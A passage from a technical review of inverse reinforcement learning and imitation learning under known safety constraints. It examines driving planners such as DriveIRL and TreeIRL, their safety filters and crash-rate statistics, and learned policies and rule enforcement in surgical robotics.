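Their experiments show how large this part can be. On random problems with 20 states, they learned from 100 trajectories and measured the worst shortfall across 1,000 new environments. IRL from a single environment had a shortfall of 0.18 or 0.24, depending on how the training environments differed. Behaviour cloning from a single environment did slightly better, at 0.15 and 0.20. Rewards learned in one environment therefore did not transfer better than copied actions, although better transfer is the usual argument for IRL. When the learner could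 choose among ten environments, the shortfall fell to 0.03 and 0.13.

Qadri and colleagues note that that argument also assumes the reward depends on features unrelated to the dynamics. Travel time is such a feature, because a minute is worth the same on any road. Being within 20 metres of a wall is not, since the same distance is safe for one vehicle and dangerous for another.

The work on recording in several environments does not include constraints, but a designer could apply the same idea to limits. Recordings made when the limit does not bind show preferences that a binding limit would hide. In the two-action example, recordings made under a limit of 90% reveal the full difference of 2. The 2023 paper also suggests learning from several experts with different constraints. Loosening a safety limit to get such recordings may be acceptable only in a simulator.

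### When the demonstrator has a different limit

So far, the expert and the learner have had the same limit while the demonstrations were recorded. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner with constraints that its teacher may not share. One of its examples is a robot that shows a vegetarian how to roast a chicken.

In the experiments, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid collects stars worth 1, plus signs worth 0.9 and dots worth 0.2. Each object reappears after collection, so the best policy is to walk to a nearby star and stay there. The learners try to match the features of the teacher's demonstrations and to avoid marked areas, giving avoidance twice the weight. There are five learners, each avoiding more of the grid than the one before. One type of teacher ignores these constraints, while the other knows them and picks the demonstrations that help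 the learner most.

| Learner | Reward with a teacher who ignores its constraints | Reward with a teacher who allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Avoids the areas around stars | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Avoids somewhat more | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Avoids still more | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Avoids the most | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The learner that stays away from stars earns almost no reward after learning from ordinary demonstrations. These show an agent walking to a star and staying there, which this learner will not do, and they give no evidence that plus signs are worth collecting. A teacher who takes the constraint into account demonstrates collecting plus signs instead. The learner then earns 7.20, exactly 90% of what the unconstrained learner earns, as expected when each plus sign is worth 0.9.

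Tschiatschek and colleagues also consider teachers who do not know the learner's constraints. They observe the learner after each round of demonstrations and adjust the next round. In the experiments, these teachers soon did almost as well as a teacher who knew the constraints from the start. A designer who already has a list of constraints can skip this process and ask the expert to give demonstrations that satisfy them.

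By contrast, in the motorway experiment by Kalweit and colleagues, a learner that had to keep right did well with demonstrations from a driver that did not. This is probably because those demonstrations revealed more about the alternatives. Kalweit and colleagues assume a demonstrator who sometimes takes worse actions, so the data show how the remaining options compare once a rule removes the best one. They also plan again under the new rule instead of matching the old behaviour.

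The driver to the station illustrates both situations. Suppose the recordings were made before the bus-lane limit, and the driver takes the three routes on 69%, 23% and 8% of mornings. Standard IRL then recovers the value of a minute, and planning with the limit gives the correct 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. But if the driver took the bus-lane route every morning, the designer could not learn from the recordings how much the driver prefers the main road to the ring road. The designer should then ask for new recordings made under the limit, even though, when the limit is binding, they don't reveal how much the driver would use the bus lane without it.

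## Known constraints in learned driving

Most of the experiments so far ran on grids or in simulators, but engineers at the self-driving company Motional have used IRL to drive real cars through Las Vegas. They knew several rules before they recorded any driving: the car must not hit anything, must stop at red lights and must stay on the road.

Demonstrations reveal a prohibition quickly only if the expert would often break it if it were allowed. This is true of red lights, since drivers often stop at them even when the junction is empty, but not of crashes, which almost nobody wants. Recordings of ordinary driving show what distances people keep from other cars, but very little about how rare crashes have to be.

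### What 1,360 hours of driving can show

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the planner in *TreeIRL* on 1,360 hours of expert driving, or 27,200 miles at an assumed average of 20 mph. A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's movements for the next few seconds. If the expert drivers had no crashes in those miles, their crash rate is below about one per 9,000 miles with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

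Real crash rates are far lower. *Quick Facts 2024*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes and 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. These figures imply about 3.3 trillion miles of driving and one reported crash per 530,000 miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so any one vehicle is in a reported crash more often than once per 530,000 miles. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists NHTSA's estimate of 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes, and its own estimate of 23.3 million when unreported crashes are included. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026.

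| Event | Average miles per event | Clean miles needed to show a rate at least this low |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is in any crash, reported or not | 142,000 | 424,000 |
| A vehicle is in a police-reported crash | 301,000 | 903,000 |
| Somebody dies | 98 million | 294 million |

The limit of one crash per 9,000 miles is 33 times the average rate of police-reported crashes. An average American driver would have a 91% chance of covering 27,200 miles without such a crash, so the clean record hardly distinguishes Motional's experts from average drivers. Showing that they crash no more often than average would take about 45,000 hours of crash-free driving at 20 mph. Showing the same for deaths would take nearly 15 million hours, or about 1,700 years of nonstop driving.

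The comparison is rough, because the national figures include motorways, bad weather and drunk drivers. The assumed speed is also probably too high. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Las Vegas dataset in which the car stood still in 29% of the recordings and drove faster than 22 mph in only 18%. At an average of 10 mph, the limit from 1,360 hours would be one crash per 4,500 miles.

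### DriveIRL: generate, check and score

Phan-Minh and colleagues trained their planner, DriveIRL, on that earlier dataset. It contains 182,032 recordings of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in total. They left out lane changes, because they mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow traffic. The planner works in three steps:

1. Generate a set of candidate trajectories, usually 50 to 150. Each follows the planned route with a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s².
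2. Discard the candidates that fail a safety filter.
3. Score the rest with a neural network and follow the one with the highest score.

Only the scoring is learned. The network receives six features of each candidate, including time to collision, distance to the vehicle ahead and how smoothly the car would move. Training uses the maximum entropy formula, with the candidates in place of all possible trajectories.

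The filter assumes that the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², building up the braking gradually for comfort. Meanwhile, every other vehicle brakes hard at 3.5 m/s². The candidate passes if the distance to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, a candidate that keeps that speed needs a gap of about 21 metres to pass the test, which is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend.

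This test approximates the safe set and takes little computation. It checks whether one particular stop would avoid a collision after the first second, rather than whether any policy could. It considers only vehicles ahead, so it enforces only one of the three rules. The generator keeps the car on the road by returning every candidate to the planned route, and other parts of the system handle red lights.

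Phan-Minh and colleagues tested DriveIRL in 3,000 simulated situations held out from training. The car hit a vehicle in front in 0.3% of them without the filter and 0.1% with it (roughly nine collisions and three). A simple program that kept a constant speed collided in 16.1%. The network therefore learned a lot about avoiding collisions from demonstrations that contained none, and the filter prevented some of the few that remained.

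On the road, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 miles with no such takeovers. This is very weak evidence for the filter, because there would have been about a 21% chance of no takeovers in 6.9 miles even if the filter had made no difference.

### TreeIRL: search first, then score

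TreeIRL keeps DriveIRL's learned score but replaces its trajectory generator. Tomov and colleagues found that most of DriveIRL's candidates brake or accelerate too much for the situation. Their planner instead builds candidates from half-second steps. At each step, the car can change its acceleration in one of five ways, which gives about 153 billion possible sequences over eight seconds. Monte Carlo tree search simulates 400 sequences, favoring branches that have gone well so far, and passes the 100 best-explored trajectories to the network, which picks the most human-like one. The search takes about 10 milliseconds.

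The search uses a handwritten reward to judge which candidates are promising. The reward includes large penalties for hitting the vehicle ahead, coming too close to it and passing a red light. For example, the penalty for hitting a car at a relative speed of 5 m/s is 250, compared with 0.5 for driving 5 m/s below the speed limit for one step. But these penalties are finite, and no later step removes a candidate that ends in a collision. The search also relies on a prediction of where other vehicles will go, so it cannot penalize a collision with a car that was wrongly predicted to stay in its lane.

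Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with the tree search alone, which follows its own first choice, and with DriveIRL with and without the filter. They ran 134 simulations of difficult cut-ins, where another car suddenly moves in just ahead, and 717 more detailed simulations of the whole driving system. They also tested on public roads in Las Vegas. The last five rows of the table are counts of events on the road.

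| | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 difficult cut-ins | 34 | 16 | 31 | 19 |
| Red lights crossed per 100 detailed simulations | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Miles driven autonomously | 64 | 88 | 116 | 268 |
| Safety takeovers | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| … to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| … because of a cut-in | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
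| … at a traffic light | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Reports of driving too slowly | 11 | 31 | 0 | 2 |

These road results are much better evidence for the filter than the 2022 test. The safety driver took over every 1.4 miles without the filter and every 6.8 miles with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from the situations the filter checks. Takeovers at traffic lights fell only from one per 8 miles to one per 13, a change that could easily be due to chance. TreeIRL, whose tree search receives the position of the next red light as an input, had one such takeover per 67 miles.

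The filter also made the car slower. Reports of slow driving rose from one per 6 miles to one per 3 miles. In the detailed simulations, collisions in which another car hit it from behind rose from 16 to 28 per 100. Those other cars replay recorded traffic and cannot react, so Tomov and colleagues treat these collisions as a sign of slowness rather than danger. They suspect that the filter often leaves too few candidates for the network to find a comfortable one.

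TreeIRL went 17.9 miles between takeovers, 12.5 times as far as DriveIRL without the filter. Only the rate of takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead improved by close to two orders of magnitude, which is how the paper describes the improvement in safety. Eleven of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers fall into none of the three listed categories. TreeIRL needed no takeovers for cut-ins or the vehicle ahead, but 268 miles without one is only enough to show that such failures happen less than about once in 90 miles.

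Takeovers are an imperfect measure of safety because the safety driver steps in before anyone knows whether the car would have crashed. Tomov and colleagues found by simulation that in many cases it would not have, but they argue that takeovers still measure how safe the car feels to a passenger.

TreeIRL adds a learned score to a tree search, so comparing it with the search alone shows the score's effect. Adding the score reduced collisions in difficult cut-ins from 31 to 19 per 100 and more than doubled the distance between takeovers. Tomov and colleagues had expected the search to provide safety and the score to provide comfort, but learning from demonstrations also improved safety, even though the designers had already written the rules into the search.

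The TreeIRL paper does not test its method with DriveIRL's filter. The combination is obvious, since the search would give the filter better candidates and the filter would remove any with collisions that the search had predicted but not excluded.

### When the filter rejects every candidate

Discarding forbidden trajectories works only if at least one candidate remains. DriveIRL's filter should usually leave one, because a candidate passes only if the car can still stop safely after following it for one second. But this holds only while other vehicles behave as predicted, and a car that cuts in can break the prediction because it was not in the lane at the previous check.

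Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 10 m/s when a car doing 5 m/s cuts in 8 metres ahead. If the other car brakes at 3.5 m/s², it stops after 3.6 metres, so the self-driving car has 11.6 metres in which to stop. Braking at 5 m/s² until it stops would take 10 metres and leave a gap of 1.6 metres, just over the required 1.5. However, the filter tests one second of braking at 5 m/s² followed by braking at 2.5 m/s², which takes at least 11 metres and leaves too small a gap. The filter therefore rejects the hardest-braking candidate, even though it was the only good option, and rejects all the others because they brake less.

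Tomov and colleagues confirm that the filter can rule out every candidate. Neither they nor Phan-Minh and colleagues specify what the car should do next. In the road tests, a safety driver was ready to take over, but a car without one needs a rule for this case. Motional's patent application, *Safety Filter for Machine Learning Planners* (2023), describes a version that scores the candidates first and then checks them from best to worst until one passes. This avoids checking the rest but does not help if none passes.

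One solution is to let the car break the rule by as little as possible. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) adds a safety layer to a motorway planner trained by reinforcement learning, with a relaxation mechanism meant to restore safety as soon as possible. A designer could also rank the constraints, as Andrews and colleagues did for the pedestrian on the crosswalk. For DriveIRL, the simplest version would be to brake as hard as the car can whenever the filter rejects every trajectory.

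TreeIRL does not have this problem, because its search always passes some candidate trajectories to the network. But if all of them end in a collision, the network still selects the one that looks most human.

### Did the rules act during training?

DriveIRL applies its filter while the car is driving, but it also applies a weaker form of the collision rule during training. The expert's exact path is not among the candidates, so training uses the nearest candidate as the demonstration. This can turn a safe demonstration into an unsafe one. Suppose the expert, driving at 10 m/s, stops in 21.5 metres, 1.5 metres short of a parked car. If the two closest candidates brake at 2 and 3 m/s², they stop after 25 and 16.7 metres. The first is closer to the expert's path, but it hits the parked car.

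Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore removed possibly unsafe candidates before looking for the nearest one. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in 1,000 simulations rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. The filter had a much smaller effect at run time, so checking the training targets may matter more than checking the finished planner's choices. The collision rate was higher still, at 5.5%, without the time to a collision as an input, which fits the earlier argument that a reward cannot penalize what its features do not show.

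TreeIRL's training also rules out colliding trajectories as targets, but its version of the maximum entropy formula sums over all the candidates, including those that collide. Training treats a colliding candidate as one the expert did not choose, so it lowers the candidate's score but does not exclude it. X-MEN instead leaves forbidden trajectories out of the sum.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, come closer to X-MEN. They estimate the partition function with a sampler that generates only collision-free trajectories. They reason that the drivers were acting under safety constraints, so the model's alternatives should satisfy those constraints too. Excluding collisions also leaves fewer trajectories to sample. They learned rewards from 80 recordings of cars crossing a roundabout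 and 150 of cars merging into a roundabout, and their method predicted other drivers' movements more accurately than two earlier IRL methods.

| System | Collision rule during training | Collision rule at run time |
|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | Unsafe candidates cannot be targets | None, or the safety filter |
| TreeIRL | Colliding candidates cannot be targets | Finite penalties in the search |
| Wu and colleagues | Only collision-free paths enter the partition function | Not tested, since the task was prediction |

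None of these studies trained the same model with and without forbidden trajectories in the sum, so they do not show how much excluding those trajectories would change the reward in real driving. The effect may be small for DriveIRL because its network receives the time to a collision as an input, so the learned reward can fit the lack of collisions in the demonstrations without favoring slow driving. In the argument about filtering after learning, the distortion was large because route length was the only feature.

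The best recent evidence that it matters when a rule is applied comes from imitation learning rather than IRL. In Cao and Borrelli's racing study of October 2026, safety steps during training cut the share of episodes with violations from 15% to 1%. The expert was fast but broke the rules in 31 of 120 episodes. Correcting the expert's actions with a safety filter and then copying the corrected actions reduced the share only to 7% and made the laps slower, so safe demonstrations were not enough to produce a safe policy.

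Most of the benefit seems to have come from where the car went during training. The method repeatedly lets the partly trained network drive and records what the expert would do in the places it reaches. Cao and Borrelli trained a new network by ordinary copying on the data from a run with safety steps, and it broke the rules in 13 of 360 episodes. A network trained the same way on data from a run without safety steps broke them in 110.

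DriveIRL learns from fixed recordings, so it cannot gain in this way. Phan-Minh and colleagues get part of the effect by randomly shifting the car's starting position and speed during training, which gives the network practice at recovering from small errors. Cao and Borrelli still consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback, because their guarantees cover only the situations in the training data. When they applied one to the careless expert, it removed every violation and added about 0.05 seconds to a five-second lap.

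### The case for learning the rules from data

Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes Motional's change from a rule-based planner at the end of a chain of separate modules to a system that learns end to end. Hu expects the new system to adapt faster to new conditions and to drive more like a person. Tomov and colleagues add that engineers have to tune handwritten rules and may have to retune them for another city or time of day.

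Balajee Kannan, Motional's vice-president of autonomy, described to Tech Brew (2025) a car that needs to turn left at a junction when traffic has backed up in front of it. A human driver might join the turning lane early, or drive on and turn later. A rule-based planner keeps trying to move over within the same small window. Nobody could write down every situation of this kind, so it makes sense to learn the behaviour from recordings.

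However, the example is about choosing well among permitted actions, so it does not justify making a planner learn for itself that it must not hit other cars. DriveIRL and TreeIRL roughly separate these two tasks, using handwritten code for the few rules that are easy to state and a learned score for everything else.

Large fleets also weaken the argument from crash rates. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day at 20 mph would cover 903,000 miles in about eight weeks, enough to show that their drivers crash no more often than average. The same fleet would need 50 years to cover 294 million miles, so even a large company would find it hard to establish a low death rate from demonstrations. A clean record also shows only that the drivers were safe, and a planner trained on their driving could still be much more dangerous, as the agent on Zhou and Li's grid was.

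Self-play provides the missing crashes in simulation. Gigaflow, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, controls every car in a simulated town and learns from its own collisions. Tomov and colleagues note that it beat earlier systems on several driving benchmarks. Their reimplementation did less well, leaving the road in 11% of their simulations, but they had no access to the original code. A designer who trains by self-play still has to put a collision penalty into the reward, so the planner learns how to obey a rule that the designer supplied.

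Data can be a better guide when people do not follow a rule as written, most clearly with speed limits. The handwritten reward in TreeIRL's search treats the limit as a target, with the same penalty for driving 2 m/s too fast as 2 m/s too slowly. In the detailed 30-second simulations, the search alone exceeded the limit for an average of 3.8 seconds and TreeIRL for 5.0. The learned score probably favours speeding because the expert drivers sometimes sped. A designer who wants a strict limit can discard every candidate that exceeds it, but the car will then drive more slowly than the traffic around it. The designer can use recordings to estimate that difference in speed, but still has to decide whether to accept it.

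## Known constraints in robotic surgery

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to clip shut and then cut two small tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Before anyone records a demonstration, surgeons already know the worst mistakes, such as cutting the wrong tube or cutting one before the clips are on. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits this phase into 17 short tasks, in which each tube gets three clips before it is cut. In keyhole surgery, each instrument enters the body through a trocar, a narrow port in the abdominal wall, and has to pivot around that port without pushing it sideways.

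| Rule | Form | What a program needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the instrument's shaft within 5 mm of the trocar's pivot point | Single-state constraint | Where the instrument is |
| Never pull harder than a set force | Single-state constraint | The force on the tissue |
| Never touch the artery while working on the duct | Trajectory constraint, or single-state once the current task is part of the state | Where the instrument and the artery are |
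| Cut a tube only after three clips are on it | Trajectory constraint | Which tube it is, and how many clips it has |
| Keep tissue stretched for at most a set time, on average | Budget constraint | When the tissue is under tension |

The rules are simple. Tracking six clips and two cuts in a fixed order takes only nine memory states. The information in the last column is harder to obtain. Hansen and colleagues recorded video, instrument positions, joint angles and jaw openings, but not forces, so a designer could not check their demonstrations against a force limit.

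### Few demonstrations and no real failures

A surgeon cannot cut a patient's artery to show a robot what to avoid. Even good demonstrations are scarce. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons: ethical and regulatory limits, the cost of operating rooms and expert surgeons, and the impossibility of repeating an operation just to collect data.

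Researchers can stage some failures on dead tissue. Hansen and colleagues recorded 13,188 normal demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, plus 5,155 in which the operator started with a misplaced instrument and then recovered. These failures are mild because they all end in success. To reuse the tissue, the operators mimed most cuts with the scissors partly open and practised clipping with clips that did not lock. They cut each gallbladder's two tubes for real only once, so the 18,343 demonstrations contain at most 68 real cuts.

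Live animals allow even less repetition. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fitted sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four live rabbits. Of the 849 demonstrations they kept, at most four include a cut with the current switched on.

### What a clean dataset can rule out

JIGSAWS, a public dataset recorded on a da Vinci surgical robot, has long been a common source of surgical demonstrations. *Towards Interpretable Motion-level Skill Assessment in Robotic Surgery* (2023) lists 39 trials of suturing, 28 of needle passing and 36 of knot tying. If none of these 103 trials violated a constraint, the violation rate would be below about 2.9% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. For needle passing alone, the limit would be about 10%.

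The data are weaker than those limits suggest. Only eight surgeons performed the trials, and four of them were novices with less than ten hours of robotic experience. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (2021) studies mistakes in the suturing and needle-passing trials, so a designer cannot assume those trials are free of errors. The surgeons also worked on practice materials without arteries, so the 103 trials provide no evidence for a rule about arteries.

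Newer datasets are larger, but many of their recordings share an organ or an animal. If rule violations come mostly from slips of the hand, each recording is a separate test. If they depend mostly on the anatomy, a hundred recordings on one organ are hardly better than one. The table gives the limit for both cases, assuming no violations. Its third row covers a set of operations performed on patients using the Versius robot, which *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes.

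| Dataset | Recordings | Limit if every recording is independent | Separate surgeons, organs, patients or animals | Limit if only those are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAWS | 103 | 2.9% | 8 surgeons | 31% |
| Pig gallbladders, normal demonstrations | 13,188 | 0.023% | 34 organs | 8.4% |
| Human gallbladder removals | 124 | 2.4% | 99 patients | 3.0% |
| Live rabbit appendix removals | 849 | 0.35% | 4 rabbits | 53% |

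The last column is probably more accurate for damage to the wrong tube. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of their organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A robot is most likely to confuse the artery and the duct in those organs, and the demonstrations include none of them.

The human operations are the most relevant, but there are only 99 of them. Surgeons in the United States remove over 750,000 gallbladders a year, so an injury rate of 3% would mean more than 22,000 injuries a year. Lowering the limit on the injury rate to one in 1,000 would take 2,995 operations without an injury.

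### Rewards learned for surgical tasks

There is almost no direct evidence on how often policies from IRL break rules in surgery. The closest study concerns electrocautery, which uses electric current to cut tissue. Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, treated the task as moving the tool to the point where one piece of tissue is attached to another. They gave the learner pairs of trajectories, with a label for the better one, and fitted a reward to the formula

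P(second is better) = exp(reward of second) / [exp(reward of first) + exp(reward of second)]

This is the maximum entropy formula with a partition function that sums over only two trajectories. The demonstrations can therefore be poor, as long as someone can rank them.

For the cutting task, a program generated 1,800 simulated trajectories and ranked them by a hidden reward for being near the attachment point. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in about 80% of simulated trials, compared with almost 90% for one trained on the hidden reward. Behaviour cloning did clearly worse, even with the same number of perfect demonstrations. On a real robot with pieces of beef, the policy succeeded in five of seven trials. In the other two, the tool stopped just short of the target, because real tissue looked different from the simulated tissue and the software reconstructed the real tissue's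 shape poorly.

Karimi and colleagues counted successes but not constraint violations, as did Puranic and colleagues in their needle-reaching task. The hidden reward also has no penalty for touching anything else. Outside surgery, *Intelligent Robotic Sonographer* (2023) learns rewards for ultrasound scanning, where experts search for the right view and their demonstrations can contradict one another.

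Rankings could be a good way to teach a known prohibition. A designer who can recognize contact with an artery in a simulator can generate thousands of trajectories that touch it and automatically rank each one below a similar trajectory that avoids it. This supplies the failures that surgeons cannot demonstrate. The learned penalty would still be finite, so the robot would also have to enforce the rule when it operates.

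Leaving the rule out during learning could also distort the reward, as in the three-route example, because a surgeon who steers around an artery takes a longer path than they otherwise would. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in surgery.

### Policies copied from demonstrations

The best-known recent results come from imitation methods that don't learn a reward. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on the pig gallbladder demonstrations. One network chooses the next task or a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer, and a second network turns that instruction into movement. The robot clipped and cut both tubes without human help in all eight test gallbladders, which came from dead pigs.

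Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. A trial also counts as a success if the robot finishes, even if it came close to causing an injury. A video on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the first network corrects it. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise such a robot and could stop it or take over at any time.

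Mazza and colleagues needed only 120 demonstrations for a simpler task. A surgeon points to a section of bowel, and the robot grasps it, waits for the surgeon to grasp the other end, and pulls it straight. They trained a small network with a separate component for each of the task's five phases. It completed the task in 17 of 20 trials on an artificial abdomen and 12 of 15 on dead pig bowel. For live pigs, they report examples but no success rate.

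π0.5, one of the larger general-purpose models in the comparison, completed none of its 20 trials. It often began to pull before securing its grasp or before the surgeon was ready. Pulling early violates a trajectory constraint that a five-state automaton could have enforced, at least if the robot could tell when its grasp was secure. The successful network learned the order from labelled phases, but it blends its components by the estimated probability of each phase, so it does not rule out pulling too early.

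Yee and colleagues did count violations. Before using live animals, they compared 31 policy designs in a simulator, with 16 episodes each, and recorded a violation whenever the shaft moved more than 10 mm from the trocar's pivot point. The share of episodes with violations ranged from 6% to 94%. In one series of designs, they let training adjust more and more of the network that processes images:

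| Adjustable blocks of the image network | Error in copying the surgeon | Episodes with a trocar violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% |

The designs that copied the surgeon's recorded actions most accurately broke the rule most often, so choosing the design with the lowest copying error would have meant choosing the most dangerous one. But the safest design never closed its jaws on tissue, so Yee and colleagues chose the one with a single adjustable block, which completed the approach in 81% of episodes without a violation.

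They retrained this design on the live rabbit demonstrations and tested it on four other live rabbits. The policy removed the appendix in three, with the surgeon telling it the current phase of the operation. In the fourth, a program that monitors the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. Under the policy's control, the shaft stayed within 0.84 mm of the pivot point. This is encouraging, but three runs without a violation only show that the violation rate is below 63%.

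None of these policies operated on a patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* notes that most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy.

### Enforcing the rules directly

Surgical robots could enforce prohibitions through virtual fixtures before they ran learned policies. With a virtual fixture, the robot limits the surgeon's movements, for example by pushing back when the instrument approaches a forbidden region. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) builds such regions directly from three-dimensional models of the patient's anatomy, whatever the shape. According to *SlicerROS2* (2025), the fixture takes only a few lines of code once software has located the anatomy.

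A virtual fixture could also serve as a safety filter for a learned policy. If the fixture was active during the demonstrations, it constrained the surgeon too, so the designer should apply the same constraints during learning.

Yee and colleagues enforced several rules in software. The robot would stop if the shaft moved 5 mm from the pivot point, which happened that day only while a person was controlling it. The policy could switch on the cutting current only if its request was strong enough, it had made the request twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator allowed it. In the three completed operations, the jaws were closed in all 108 recorded samples with the current on.

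Formal verification can check a policy before it runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained a simulated robot to lift fat away from a kidney tumour. The reward was written by hand, so this is not IRL, but the constraints were known in advance. The tool had to stay inside a workspace that excluded the spine and ribs, and one version of the training subtracted 1 from the reward at each step that broke this rule.

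To check the finished policy, Pore and colleagues divided its possible inputs into small ranges and calculated which actions it could choose in each. Across 11 limits, an average of 3.07% of the input space led to a forbidden action with the penalty, compared with 27.02% without it. With the penalty, nine of the limits had no violations, but the one that protects the spine was violated in 24.4% of the input space. The robot exposed about the same share of the tumour with or without the penalty.

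Pore and colleagues call these percentages a "violation rate", but they measure a share of possible inputs, not of trajectories. A policy might never encounter the dangerous 3% of inputs, or it might encounter some of them on every run. In 1,000 simulated runs, the policy rarely encountered such inputs.

| Study | How the policy was made | Most realistic test | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
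| Karimi and colleagues | Reward learned from ranked trajectories | Beef | A box that limits where the policy can send the tool |
| Pore and colleagues | Handwritten reward | Simulation | A penalty during training and a check afterwards |
| Kim and colleagues | Imitation | Dead pig organs | Demonstrations of recovery, and a supervising surgeon |
| Mazza and colleagues | Imitation | Live pigs, without a success rate | A controller that keeps the trocar's pivot point fixed, and cues from the surgeon |
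| Yee and colleagues | Imitation | Live rabbits | Limits on the trocar, joints and current, and a surgeon who set the phase |

The limits that software enforced directly mostly concerned the robot itself, such as where its shaft was or whether its jaws were closed. Rules about the patient's anatomy depended much more on the training data and on people.

### When the robot cannot be sure where the artery is

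A program can enforce "do not touch the artery" only by checking an estimate of where the artery is. Pore and colleagues assume that scans taken before the operation show where the organs are, but tissue shifts when the patient breathes and deforms when an instrument pulls on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) points out that Pore and colleagues' policy depends heavily on accurate positions and performs poorly when the patient moves.

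Suppose the estimated distance between the scissors and the artery has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 mm. A filter that stops the scissors at an estimated distance of zero would be too late half the time. It would have to stop them at 9.3 mm to reduce the chance of contact to one in 1,000, and at 14.3 mm to reduce it to one in a million. The robot has to put its scissors around a tube right next to the artery, so these margins would probably make the operation impossible.

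An error of 3 mm is realistic for some systems. Yee and colleagues cite errors of 2.6 to 3.0 mm for the best methods that locate instruments from video without markers, and 5.4 to 12.4 mm when something blocks the view. Sensors on the instrument locate it more accurately, but they do not locate the artery. The hard constraint on the true distance therefore becomes a probability bound, and its limit depends on the quality of the robot's perception.

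A robot can also misidentify what it sees. In the study by Mazza and colleagues, two of the three failures on dead pig bowel occurred because the robot grasped two loops at once. The rule "only one loop between the jaws" is easy to write, but a program cannot enforce it if two loops look like one. Hansen and colleagues label the tubes "left" and "right" because the left one is typically the duct. If a patient's tubes cross, a robot could cut the wrong one while obeying every rule about the left tube.

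Rules about order have the same weakness. Yee and colleagues trained a network to recognize four phases from video. Because the phases always come in the same order, they allowed its answer only to move forwards. On a dead rabbit, the network typically reached the final phase, cutting, within 11 seconds, and the rule then prevented it from going back. In the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon on 24.6% of control steps, about as often as random guessing among four phases would, which is why the surgeon had to set the phase.

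Surgeons deal with the same uncertainty by getting a clear view before any irreversible step. Before clipping, they clear away tissue until they can see both tubes separately, which they call the critical view of safety. Hansen and colleagues had people clear the tissue before the recordings began. A designer could similarly prevent the robot from clipping or cutting until its perception system can tell the tubes apart with a chosen level of confidence, and have it hand control back to the surgeon otherwise. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a related approach in which the robot's share of control depends on how certain it is.

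That rule works only if the robot's confidence falls when it is wrong. The best test of this would use the abnormal 10% of organs that Hansen and colleagues left out.
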